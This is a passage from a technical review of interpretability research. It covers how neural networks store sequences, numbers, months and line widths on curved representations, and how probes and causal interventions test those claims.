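Momeni and colleagues also looked for the code in recordings from 20 epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted in their brains and listened to 152 short spoken sentences. The analysis used 59 electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes speech, and these came from only nine of the patients. As they had with the LSTM, they measured how the combined response changed from one phoneme to the next.

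The changes got smaller as the word went on, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between size and position over 1,110 phonemes. Momeni and colleagues still found this decline when they compared phonemes of similar predictability, apart from a rise at the fourth position among the least predictable ones. This comparison matters because later phonemes are usually easier to predict and predictable sounds produce weaker responses, which could otherwise have explained the decline. The directions of the changes were weakly aligned for two consonants or two vowels, and close to perpendicular for a consonant and a vowel.

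This evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence from networks. Nobody edited the brain's responses, so the recordings can't show that the brain uses their size to track position. A response that is strong early in a word and then fades would produce the same decline. Researchers already knew that this region separates consonants from vowels. The data also contain too few repetitions of each phoneme at each position to test for rotation.

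### Does magnitude carry information in transformers?

Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion codes can arise in transformers, but they did not test any. They acknowledge that the code suits only recall in forward or reverse order, because reaching the fifth token means first removing the four stronger ones. A transformer has less need for such a code, since its attention can access a separate activation for every earlier token. They argue that large models are still under pressure to compress, because they have far more features than dimensions. Their results suggest the opposite, since linear codes replaced onion codes as the GRUs grew, but the size of the task did not increase with the size of the networks.

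The architecture of most transformers also seems poorly suited to encoding information in magnitude. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, each block in the common "pre-norm" design rescales the residual stream to a standard size before processing it. The block's computation therefore depends much more on the stream's direction than on its length.

The nearest parallel to an onion code is in transformers that have no built-in signal for position. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found that the variance of the attention output shrinks along the sequence, even before training. This happens because attention averages over more vectors at later positions. If it spreads evenly over t independent vectors of similar size, the length of their average is proportional to 1/√t,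 so it halves between the first position and the fourth. Chi and colleagues report that the shrinkage survives training, but *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) found that length becomes a less reliable guide to position once small transformers have learned a task. After the first layer, the similarity between nearby activations was generally a better guide.

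An activation's length seems to carry very little information about other concepts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only an activation's length did little better than chance, while those given only its direction did about as well as probes given the full activation. However, none of these concepts involves order, which is what an onion code stores.

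Changing an activation's length can still harm a model's performance. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) rotated or rescaled activations in the language model Pythia-410M, moving them equally far. An activation of length 20, for example, moves a distance of 5 if it turns by about 14 degrees or becomes a quarter longer or shorter. Rotation damaged next-word prediction up to 43 times as much as rescaling did. But on a test of subject–verb agreement, rescaling by a distance of 5 lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%.

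Vardhan and Teja propose that length encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure, but the correlation they found is only 0.14, so length accounts for about 2% of the variation in depth. The pattern also doesn't hold in TinyLlama, which uses a different kind of normalisation. In that model, rescaling damaged prediction about five times as much as rotation did.

Rescaling could also do damage even if the length encodes nothing. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) points out that the update from a pre-norm layer doesn't grow with the residual stream, so a longer stream turns less at each layer. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a stream of length 20 by 14 degrees and a stream of length 40 by 7 degrees. The paper also proposes that length acts as the model's confidence in what the direction represents, which would be a different role from marking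 position.

Most of this evidence concerns the total length of an activation, which an onion code doesn't depend on. In the toy state (1, 0.1), the order of the tokens is clear because one component is ten times the other, and normalising by length leaves that ratio unchanged. The successful probe for the GRUs normalises the state before it decodes each token. A transformer could therefore store an ordered list as an onion inside a single activation, and a probe that measures only the length would miss it.

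None of these transformer studies searched for such a list. State-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, may be a better place to look. Like GRUs, they store everything they retain from the input in a fixed-size state, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about state-space models. The same comparison of linear swaps and onion edits would work on a small state-space model trained to repeat lists.

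## Does the network compute with the geometry it displays?

Csordás and colleagues could explain the onion code because they worked out both how the network stores a sequence and how it reads the tokens back. Most findings about curves in language models cover only how values are stored. Later layers might use the order of the values, for example by rotating a point around a circle to add to an angle. But they might also look up each value separately, in which case any arrangement of distinguishable points would work.

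Researchers have to trace the network's algorithm to tell these apart. They have done so in some detail for addition, line breaks in fixed-width text, and questions about months and weekdays.

### Adding numbers by turning a dial

On a clock face, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Adding numbers that wrap around amounts to adding angles. A network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, and it can't add two angles just by adding their vectors, because the sum of unit vectors at angles α and β points halfway between them, at (α + β)/2. To reach α + β, it can multiply:

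cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this "clock" algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 on reaching 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through those pairs, it also got nearly all the others right, so it wasn't relying on memorised answers.

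The network first looks up the cosine and sine of 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113 for a few whole numbers k. Each k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The attention heads and neurons combine these values into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/113. For each possible answer c, the output weights then compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is correct.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from the two nearest wrong ones, which lie only 3.2 degrees away and score 0.998 to its 1. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Answers close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

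Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights. The matrix that turns neuron activity into output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. Along each direction, the predicted cosine or sine of the sum explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. Replacing the network's output scores with the formula slightly improved its predictions. Removing the five circles' frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies improved it a little.

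But the same circle can support a different algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, point to the "pizza" algorithm that Zhong and colleagues found in some small transformers trained on modular addition. In this algorithm, adding the vectors gives a vector that points at half the summed angle, and the neurons then double that angle.

A circle can also be present but invisible in the usual plots. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found a dense mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mixture to analysing the numbers in their ordinary order. If each number is written as a power of a suitable base, multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered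 by exponent, a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 also shows a few clean frequencies.

### The number helix in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the clock algorithm in three language models trained on ordinary text, using sums such as "27+38=" with both numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

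In GPT-J, the activations for numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 and also drift along a roughly straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for each number *a* as a weighted sum of nine functions: *a* itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle plus a line makes a helix, so they call their model a generalised helix. The choice of periods is partly a judgement call. They included 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10, and the peak at period 2 disappears if the analysis includes one more number.

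To add 38 to 27, a model using this code would turn every circle by 38 steps. This moves the position on the period-10 circle from 7 to 5, the last digit of the answer, and the position on the period-100 circle from 27 to 65. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the first circle but only 3.6 degrees on the second, so the second mostly gives the approximate size of the answer.

Adding numbers by their positions on a straight line would require extreme precision, even though a line seems simpler. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, the number nearest the result was the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

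To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with a fitted version of the right number's activation, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
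| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix did better than the top nine principal components on addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect, so the original helix's success isn't just due to a flexible formula. The original did worse than the principal components on multiplication, division and the equation, so GPT-J probably represents something about numbers that the helix misses.

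Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 use these to build a helix for a + b, and the blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the answer.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% are ten too low and 28% are ten too high, as one would expect if the model reads the period-10 circle correctly but is imprecise about the overall size. Failing to carry a digit could also produce errors of ten, but the ten-too-low errors were no more common when the last digits required a carry.

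Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication step, the products of sines and cosines, so they know what enters and leaves layers 14 to 18 but not how those layers compute the output. The pizza algorithm or another method could produce the same helix for the sum. In Llama, that helix also had a weaker effect on the answer than in the other two models, and the researchers suspect that Llama uses additional methods.

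### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model trained on them has to predict the breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum." would bring it to 52, so the model should predict a line break, whereas a shorter name such as "tin" would fit.

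The model receives tokens without their lengths in characters, so it has to estimate how many characters the current line contains so far. Each of the important attention heads in the first layer attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention still on the line break therefore indicates how many tokens have passed. The head's output corresponds roughly to that number times the average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the heads have different ranges, so their sum is a curve. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

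Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting one-dimensional curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicts the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, a result that on its own could easily have led them to conclude that the counts lie on a straight line.

The similarity between two counts falls below zero, rises and then falls again as they get farther apart on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this rippling to limited space. Ideally, each count would resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others, but that would take about 150 dimensions.

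A circle shows what happens when there are fewer. Five dimensions have room for a constant and the cosine and sine of one and two cycles. If these are equally strong, two points separated by an angle θ have a similarity of

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

This is 1 at θ = 0, falls to zero at 72 degrees and −0.25 near 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The ripples are a side effect of keeping nearby counts distinguishable in a small space. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need vectors of very different lengths, and the model's normalisation steps remove most differences in length.

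At tokens that mark line breaks, the model represents the width of the line that has just ended on a similar curve. It compares the curve for the count with the curve for the width using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another, and attends most where the dot product of the two results is largest.

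If the counts and widths lie on two matching circles, with count i at angle iδ and width w at angle wδ, their dot product is cos((w − i)δ). This is largest when the count equals the width, which is too late to be useful. If the head first rotates the count circle by 5δ, the dot product is largest when five characters remain. The same rotation works for every width, so the head doesn't need a separate rule for each. If the counts and widths lay on a straight line instead, their product would keep growing with the count, with no peak near the end of the line of text.

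The real heads transform the rippled curves in a similar way. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the probe directions for counts and those for widths never exceeds about 0.25. Multiplying the directions by a boundary head's matrices raises it to nearly 1 for counts slightly below the width. In another head from the same layer, the similarities show almost no pattern.

One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain in the line, because it can give the same output for two different numbers. One head's output is nearly the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17. The model has about three such heads in a layer, with different offsets. The sum of their outputs traces a curve as the number of remaining characters changes, and two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance.

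**Checking whether the word fits.** Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot one against the other, the words that fit lie on one side of a diagonal line. "Aluminum." needs 10 characters and only 8 remain, so it lies on the side that calls for a line break. A classifier based on this boundary achieved an AUC of 0.91 on real text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

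### Testing the line-break account

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional count subspace in an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also changed the count in the aluminium example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. A similar edit worked on the two-dimensional curve that represents the number of characters remaining.

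Knowing the mechanism also helped them find a way to disrupt it. Records of changes to computer code use "@@" as a separator, and some of the counting heads attend to it as if it were a line break. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt, without changing the line length, disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions they tried had only a moderate effect, but those that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

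Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles next words that take up several tokens. They think the straight boundary is only part of the final step.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. The model has circles for months and weekdays, but it doesn't get this answer by turning the month circle halfway round.

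They first located the addition using distributed alignment search, the method that failed to find separate positions in the small GRUs. At the last token, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, they could swap the starting value and the number of steps separately. Across questions about months, weekdays and hours, these swaps gave the intended answer 93 to 99% of the time. Just after the block, they could swap the result, which worked 85 to 98% of the time. The model also used this block for ordinary sums such as "6+8=".

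The sum was available several layers before the result appeared on a month circle. Probes for a circular answer at the last token succeeded reliably only from layers 22 to 25 onwards.

Patching between different kinds of question provided the most direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues took the result of "6+8=" at layer 18 and inserted it into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, Llama tended to answer "14". Patches from months to sums produced the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and never produced the name of a month.

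Llama gave different numbers for 3 and 15. A result on the month circle could not have done this, because both correspond to March and would be at the same point. Llama had also computed the right sum for many questions it got wrong. When asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, it named the wrong month, but a patch could still get it to output 30, the correct sum.

### Base-10 circles inside a calendar question

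Feucht and colleagues next trained linear probes on ordinary sums to read the cosine and sine of the answer for various periods. The clearest periods included 2, 5 and 10. The same probes also showed base-10 circles in questions about months, weekdays and hours, which they had not been trained on.

August is month 8, so six months later is month 14. The period-10 circle represents 14 by its last digit, 4, so it cannot distinguish 14 from 4. Neither can the circles with periods 2 and 5. Feucht and colleagues also found features with periods of 20, 50 and 100, which can distinguish the two numbers. For example, 14 and 4 are on opposite sides of a period-20 circle.

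They then changed Llama's answers to calendar questions by setting these cosines and sines to the values for a different sum. This worked well on average, but they had to make the circles ten times their usual size, and the change largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". They conclude that these features may not be enough on their own to override what later layers do.

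Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy from 95% to 24% on sums and from 92% to 41% on weekday questions with shifts of one to seven days. When Feucht and colleagues instead set all the other neurons in that layer to zero, accuracy was still 86% on sums and 90% on the weekday questions.

The neurons fall into groups by period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to 22 on that group's circle. Two neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them made Llama more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

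These neurons may also help explain the multiplication step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward blocks multiplies two readings of the activation. On the hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The clock algorithm needs such products, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons follow its formulas.

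Llama's mistakes are also evidence against the idea that it adds months by rotating around a circle, because rotation should make passing December no harder than passing June. With shifts of up to 24 months, Llama answered every question correctly when the starting month's number plus the shift was 12 or less, but only 55% of the rest. It gets 97% of ordinary sums right, so it seems to have trouble converting the sum back to a month.

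The account fits weekdays less well. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday results into sums, the answers were four too high, as if Monday were day 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as day 0. They say they don't understand how the days map to numbers in Llama, though removing the 28 neurons shows that weekday questions depend on the same addition block.

### Why moving the day still changed the answer

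Engels and colleagues swapped the starting weekday at its own token, before the model had added anything, so their results are compatible with base-10 addition.

The timing is also consistent with this. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found that patching the day token stopped working after layer 17, much as the earlier swaps did, and just before the block that does the addition. So the weekday plane can carry the day that goes into the sum, even though the addition happens at another token and on other circles.

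The circle for the answer in Mistral's later layers is also weaker evidence that the model adds angles than it seemed. In Llama, such a circle appears only after the model has computed the sum, so Mistral's circle could just as well come from converting the sum back to a day. But Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama, and Mistral may work differently.

### What evidence shows that a network uses a shape?

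A network may not use a value that a probe can read from its activations. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama 3.2 1B how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples, and the model answered 8. Yet linear probes could predict the number of repetitions almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to a late feed-forward block that writes "8" whatever the count. The probes were fitted to only 13 prompts, and longer lists also make longer prompts, so the probes may have measured prompt length instead of the count. Either way, the model's answer did not match the number that the probes could read.

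Patching a subspace gives stronger evidence because it shows that later layers depend on what the subspace contains, but it doesn't show that they depend on the order of the values. Suppose August and March swapped places on the month circle. A network that adds by rotating around the circle would start making mistakes, while one that looks up a number for each month could still work if its look-up table changed to match. Patching only replaces one month with another on the existing circle, so it can't distinguish these two networks.

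To show that a network uses the shape, we need evidence of an operation that works only because the values are in order. The best evidence comes from the weights. In the modular addition network, the output weights follow the cosines and sines of the possible answers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a boundary head's matrices align every count with a slightly larger width, which would not work if the counts were in random order.

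When researchers can't read the operation from the weights, they can test for behavior that a look-up table wouldn't produce. Examples are GPT-J's errors of ten and the transfer of Llama's addition probes to calendar questions. By this standard, the evidence that networks compute with the base-10 circles is fairly good, but it is weaker for the month circle because the swaps show only that Llama reads the starting month from it.

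But a curve and a set of detectors can be two descriptions of the same computation. Gurnee and colleagues could also describe the character count with ten dictionary features, each active over one stretch of the curve. They regard both descriptions as correct, but the one with separate features is longer because it lists many connections that a single twist of the curve summarises. Similarly, a network with twelve month detectors would also be rotating a circle if the connections between them followed the same pattern all the way round.

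Llama might still use the order of the months when it converts August to 8, or 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how Llama converts the sum back to a month, so it could use either the circle or a separate look-up for each number.

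## What can probes recover from a curved feature?

Most studies of curved features begin with a probe. A linear probe multiplies an activation's coordinates by fixed weights, sums the results, and adds a constant. How accurately it predicts from a curved feature depends on which function of the concept the researcher trains it to predict.

### Regressing the weekday on a circle

Take the flat circle from earlier, with day j at (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7), and fit a linear probe for the day number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The best fit is

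predicted j = 3 − cos(2πj/7) − 2.08 sin(2πj/7).

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Prediction | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

The probe explains 66% of the variance in the day's number (R² = 0.66). Its worst errors are at Monday and Sunday, which are neighbours on the circle but six apart in number. A researcher might conclude that the network represents the weekday only roughly, even though every day is at exactly the right point on the circle. If the targets are instead the cosine and sine of the day's angle, as in the circular probe that Engels and colleagues used for patching, R² is 1. A poor fit can therefore result from the choice of target even when the feature is present.

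Real loops bend through more dimensions, which raises the probe's score for predicting the day number but creates another problem. The table uses the two-, four- and six-dimensional weekday loops from earlier. For the "unseen day" columns, I fit the probe to six days, predict the seventh, and repeat this for each day. A negative R² means the probe predicts worse than always guessing the average.

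| Dimensions | Day number, all days | Day number, unseen day | Cosine and sine, all days | Cosine and sine, unseen day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −0.36 | 1.00 | −0.36 |

In six dimensions, the probe has six weights and a constant, enough to fit any seven labels. It would fit just as well if the days were in random order. Since all the days are equally far apart, the labels of six days give no information about the label of the seventh. Of the probes that fit those six, the one with the smallest weights predicts their average for the seventh.

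Researchers usually have many prompts for each day and hold some of them back for testing. The six-dimensional probe would pass that test because it was trained on prompts for every day. Researchers would see the problem only if they held back all the prompts for some days.

### A good fit to a bent line

Neither a high linear probe score nor a large gap between linear and non-linear probes is a safe basis for inferring how a feature is encoded. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe for years, for example, succeeded on what turned out to be a curve. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) follows the usual rule, under which a high linear score suggests a linear encoding and a large gap indicates a non-linear one.

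Research on numbers shows why a high linear probe score doesn't rule out a curved feature. Zhu and colleagues used linear probes and concluded that language models encode numbers linearly, while AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) argues that both results can be right, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

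One researcher recorded activations for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then compared the distances between activations with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms. At the best layers of Llama, the differences between logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, compared with 14 to 32% for the differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithmic differences also fit the distances better at all 16 of the later layers in both models.

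A linear probe can fit a curved feature well. If a network stored only the logarithm of a number, a linear probe for the number itself would have an R² of 0.99 on the whole numbers from 50 to 100, and 0.76 on those from 1 to 1,000. A real activation has thousands of other coordinates that could improve the fit.

Cacioli's probe had the same problem as the six-dimensional weekday loop. It fit only 26 numbers using 4,096 coordinates, so its R² was 1.0 at every layer and couldn't be used to choose between them. Interventions did distinguish the layers. At layer 5 of Llama, moving activations along the probe's direction affected number comparisons 4.1 times as much as moving them in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. The later layers might still use the numbers in a way that a single direction doesn't capture.

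His results also don't rule out the base-10 circles that other researchers have found. Above 20, he tested only multiples of ten, so his data could hardly have shown a pattern in the last digit.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a non-linear probe may compute a feature that the network never computed. For example, a linear probe can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days on the flat weekday circle, but a small non-linear probe can. The non-linear probe can work out this grouping from each day's position on the circle, so its success doesn't show that the network has a "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" feature.

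### Comparing candidate shapes

One way to avoid choosing the wrong target is to compare several. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, the method that Tiblias and colleagues used for dates and durations, does this with distances. If a candidate shape puts two values at a distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ), the method looks for the linear map W that minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

summed over pairs of activations. For a circle of dates, d = 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the fraction of a year between the two dates, going the shorter way round. For a line, d is just the difference between the dates.

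The score is based on stress, which is the squared mismatch between actual and target distances on held-out activations, divided by the sum of the squared target distances. Tiblias and colleagues report the negative logarithm of stress, so higher scores are better. To check for overfitting, they shuffled the labels in one task. The score fell from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5, so the method doesn't find a good fit in just any set of activations.

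They applied it to models from three families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. When the prompt asked who did something first, the dates in the smaller models fitted a circle best. When it asked who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, but the researchers had spaced the durations in their prompts logarithmically, and they say this might have produced the result. For cities around the world, a sphere narrowly fitted best in all three models they tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29 and the runner-up 2.12.

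Such near-ties may arise because different linear maps can turn the same curve into different shapes. One linear map turns the six-dimensional weekday loop into a perfect circle, and another turns it into seven evenly spaced points on a straight line, so both shapes would have zero stress. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several representations of a concept at once, but a single curve projected in different ways would produce the same scores. The best-fitting shape is present in the activations but may describe only part of their arrangement.

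### A probe for every value

In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) study *feature fields*, which are features that are themselves functions, such as a belief that assigns a probability to every possible position. Their *linear field probe* assigns a weight vector Ψ(z) to each point z in the function's domain, and its reading at z is the dot product x · Ψ(z), where x is the activation vector. They prove that the geometry of these weight vectors fully determines which functions the activations can represent linearly.

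For example, suppose the weekday circle is Ψ(z) = (cos z, sin z). An activation at angle θ then gives the reading cos(z − θ), which has one peak, at the right day. Any other nonzero activation in the plane gives a reading a cos z + b sin z, which also has a single peak. Representing "either Monday or Thursday" with a peak at each would therefore take a curve that spans more dimensions.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the bell curve. The researchers then trained a classifier at each layer to identify the bell curve's average from nine options, 300 to 700 in steps of 50.

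Accuracy on held-out activations rose from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last. That alone would be unremarkable, because nine unrelated categories could score as well. Three other findings suggest a continuous curve:

- Neighbouring averages had similar weight vectors, and the similarity changed smoothly with the distance between them.
- The researchers could estimate the vector for an average such as 350 from the vectors on either side, without training on it.
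- A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs, but got worse further along.

The estimate from neighbouring vectors is the most demanding of these checks. On the flat weekday circle, the average of Monday's and Wednesday's vectors points in the same direction as Tuesday's, with a cosine similarity of 1. The similarity falls to 0.43 on the four-dimensional loop and to −0.26 on the six-dimensional one. The check therefore works only if the tested values are close together relative to how sharply the curve bends.

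The weight vectors describe how to read a value, which can be quite different from how the network stores it. Suppose the weekdays lie on a long, thin ellipse, at (10 cos θ, sin θ). A probe needs a weight of 0.1 on the first coordinate to read the cosine and a weight of 1 on the second to read the sine, so the weight vectors form an ellipse stretched the other way. Sarfati and colleagues warn that the geometry of their probes doesn't show where the activations lie.

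### Learning which functions are readable

The manifold probe that Modell used on release years and places needs neither a list of shapes nor a division into classes. It finds each readable function f and its weights w by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz.

Here zᵢ is the concept's value for input i, such as a song's release date, and b is a constant. The function f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, because otherwise it could be zero everywhere and perfectly predictable. The two penalties discourage large weights and sharp bends in f, and the data determine the strength of each penalty.

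On the flat weekday circle, such a probe would find the cosine and the sine, each with an R² of 1. Any function uncorrelated with both would have an R² of 0, so the number of readable functions matches the embedding dimension. The day number's R² of 0.66 is the share of its variance that the cosine and sine account for.

In Llama 2 7B, the most readable function of time did about as well at every layer as an ordinary probe for the year. For places in the United States, the most readable function of location was easier to read than either latitude or longitude. Three functions of location were much easier to read than the rest, so a probe trained only on latitude and longitude would miss some of the readable information about location.

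Modell tested steering by fitting a three-dimensional curve at each of 32 layers and trying 70 target years per layer, for a total of 2,240 interventions per title. Their success depended heavily on the target year. Llama still completed the prompt with a year about as often as without steering, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the interventions mostly changed the year without breaking the answer. Modell compared them only with unsteered runs, not with steering along a straight line.

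The method also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the input. Release dates are unlikely to meet this assumption. A song from 1977 is more likely to be disco than one from 1997, so part of the fitted curve could represent musical style. The probe needs many more examples than the activation has coordinates. Modell estimates that the largest models might require tens of thousands of examples, and suggests reducing the activations with PCA first when fewer are available.

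### When the map is too flexible

All three methods read the activations linearly, which would be a problem for representations like the onion code, where standard linear probes failed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that allowing any non-linear map instead can make a successful test meaningless.

The paper takes distributed alignment search and replaces its rotation with any invertible function. A network and an algorithm are aligned if every swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The main theorem says that some such function then aligns *any* network with *any* algorithm for the task, provided that:

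- there are only countably many possible inputs, as with text;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", give a rough idea of why. Each prompt has its own activation, so an unrestricted map can label each activation with a day and a shift, and store the two labels in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can send the new pair of labels to any activation that produces the right answer. Every swap then succeeds, whatever the network does internally, because the map itself contains all the answers.

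This also happens in practice. In one experiment, Pythia models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm proposed for this task checks the order of the names, then picks one. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, including those with 31 and 70 million. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models. So the alignment here didn't require the theorem's last condition, that the network solves the task.

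### How to limit the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. The researchers say this inclines them to favour linear maps, but they can't justify the intuition formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

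*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. This only weakly supports linear maps, because most of the searches assumed linearity. The onion edit suggests a compromise between linear maps and unrestricted non-linear ones. Its formula is non-linear in position, but its form is specific enough that the edit can fail, as it often did on the control networks.

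An older debate about probes produced other ways to limit their complexity. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which test how well a probe can memorise random labels. Voita and Titov proposed measuring the information needed to describe the labels with the probe's help, which penalises complicated probes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that this debate never settled how flexible a probe should be.

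Another safeguard is to test on values that weren't in the training set. As with the weekdays, this is a much stricter test than holding back only prompts. The non-linear maps worked on held-out sentences that used familiar names, but they scored low when the test sentences contained only new names. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn one that generalises.

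### Which changes would leave the claim true?

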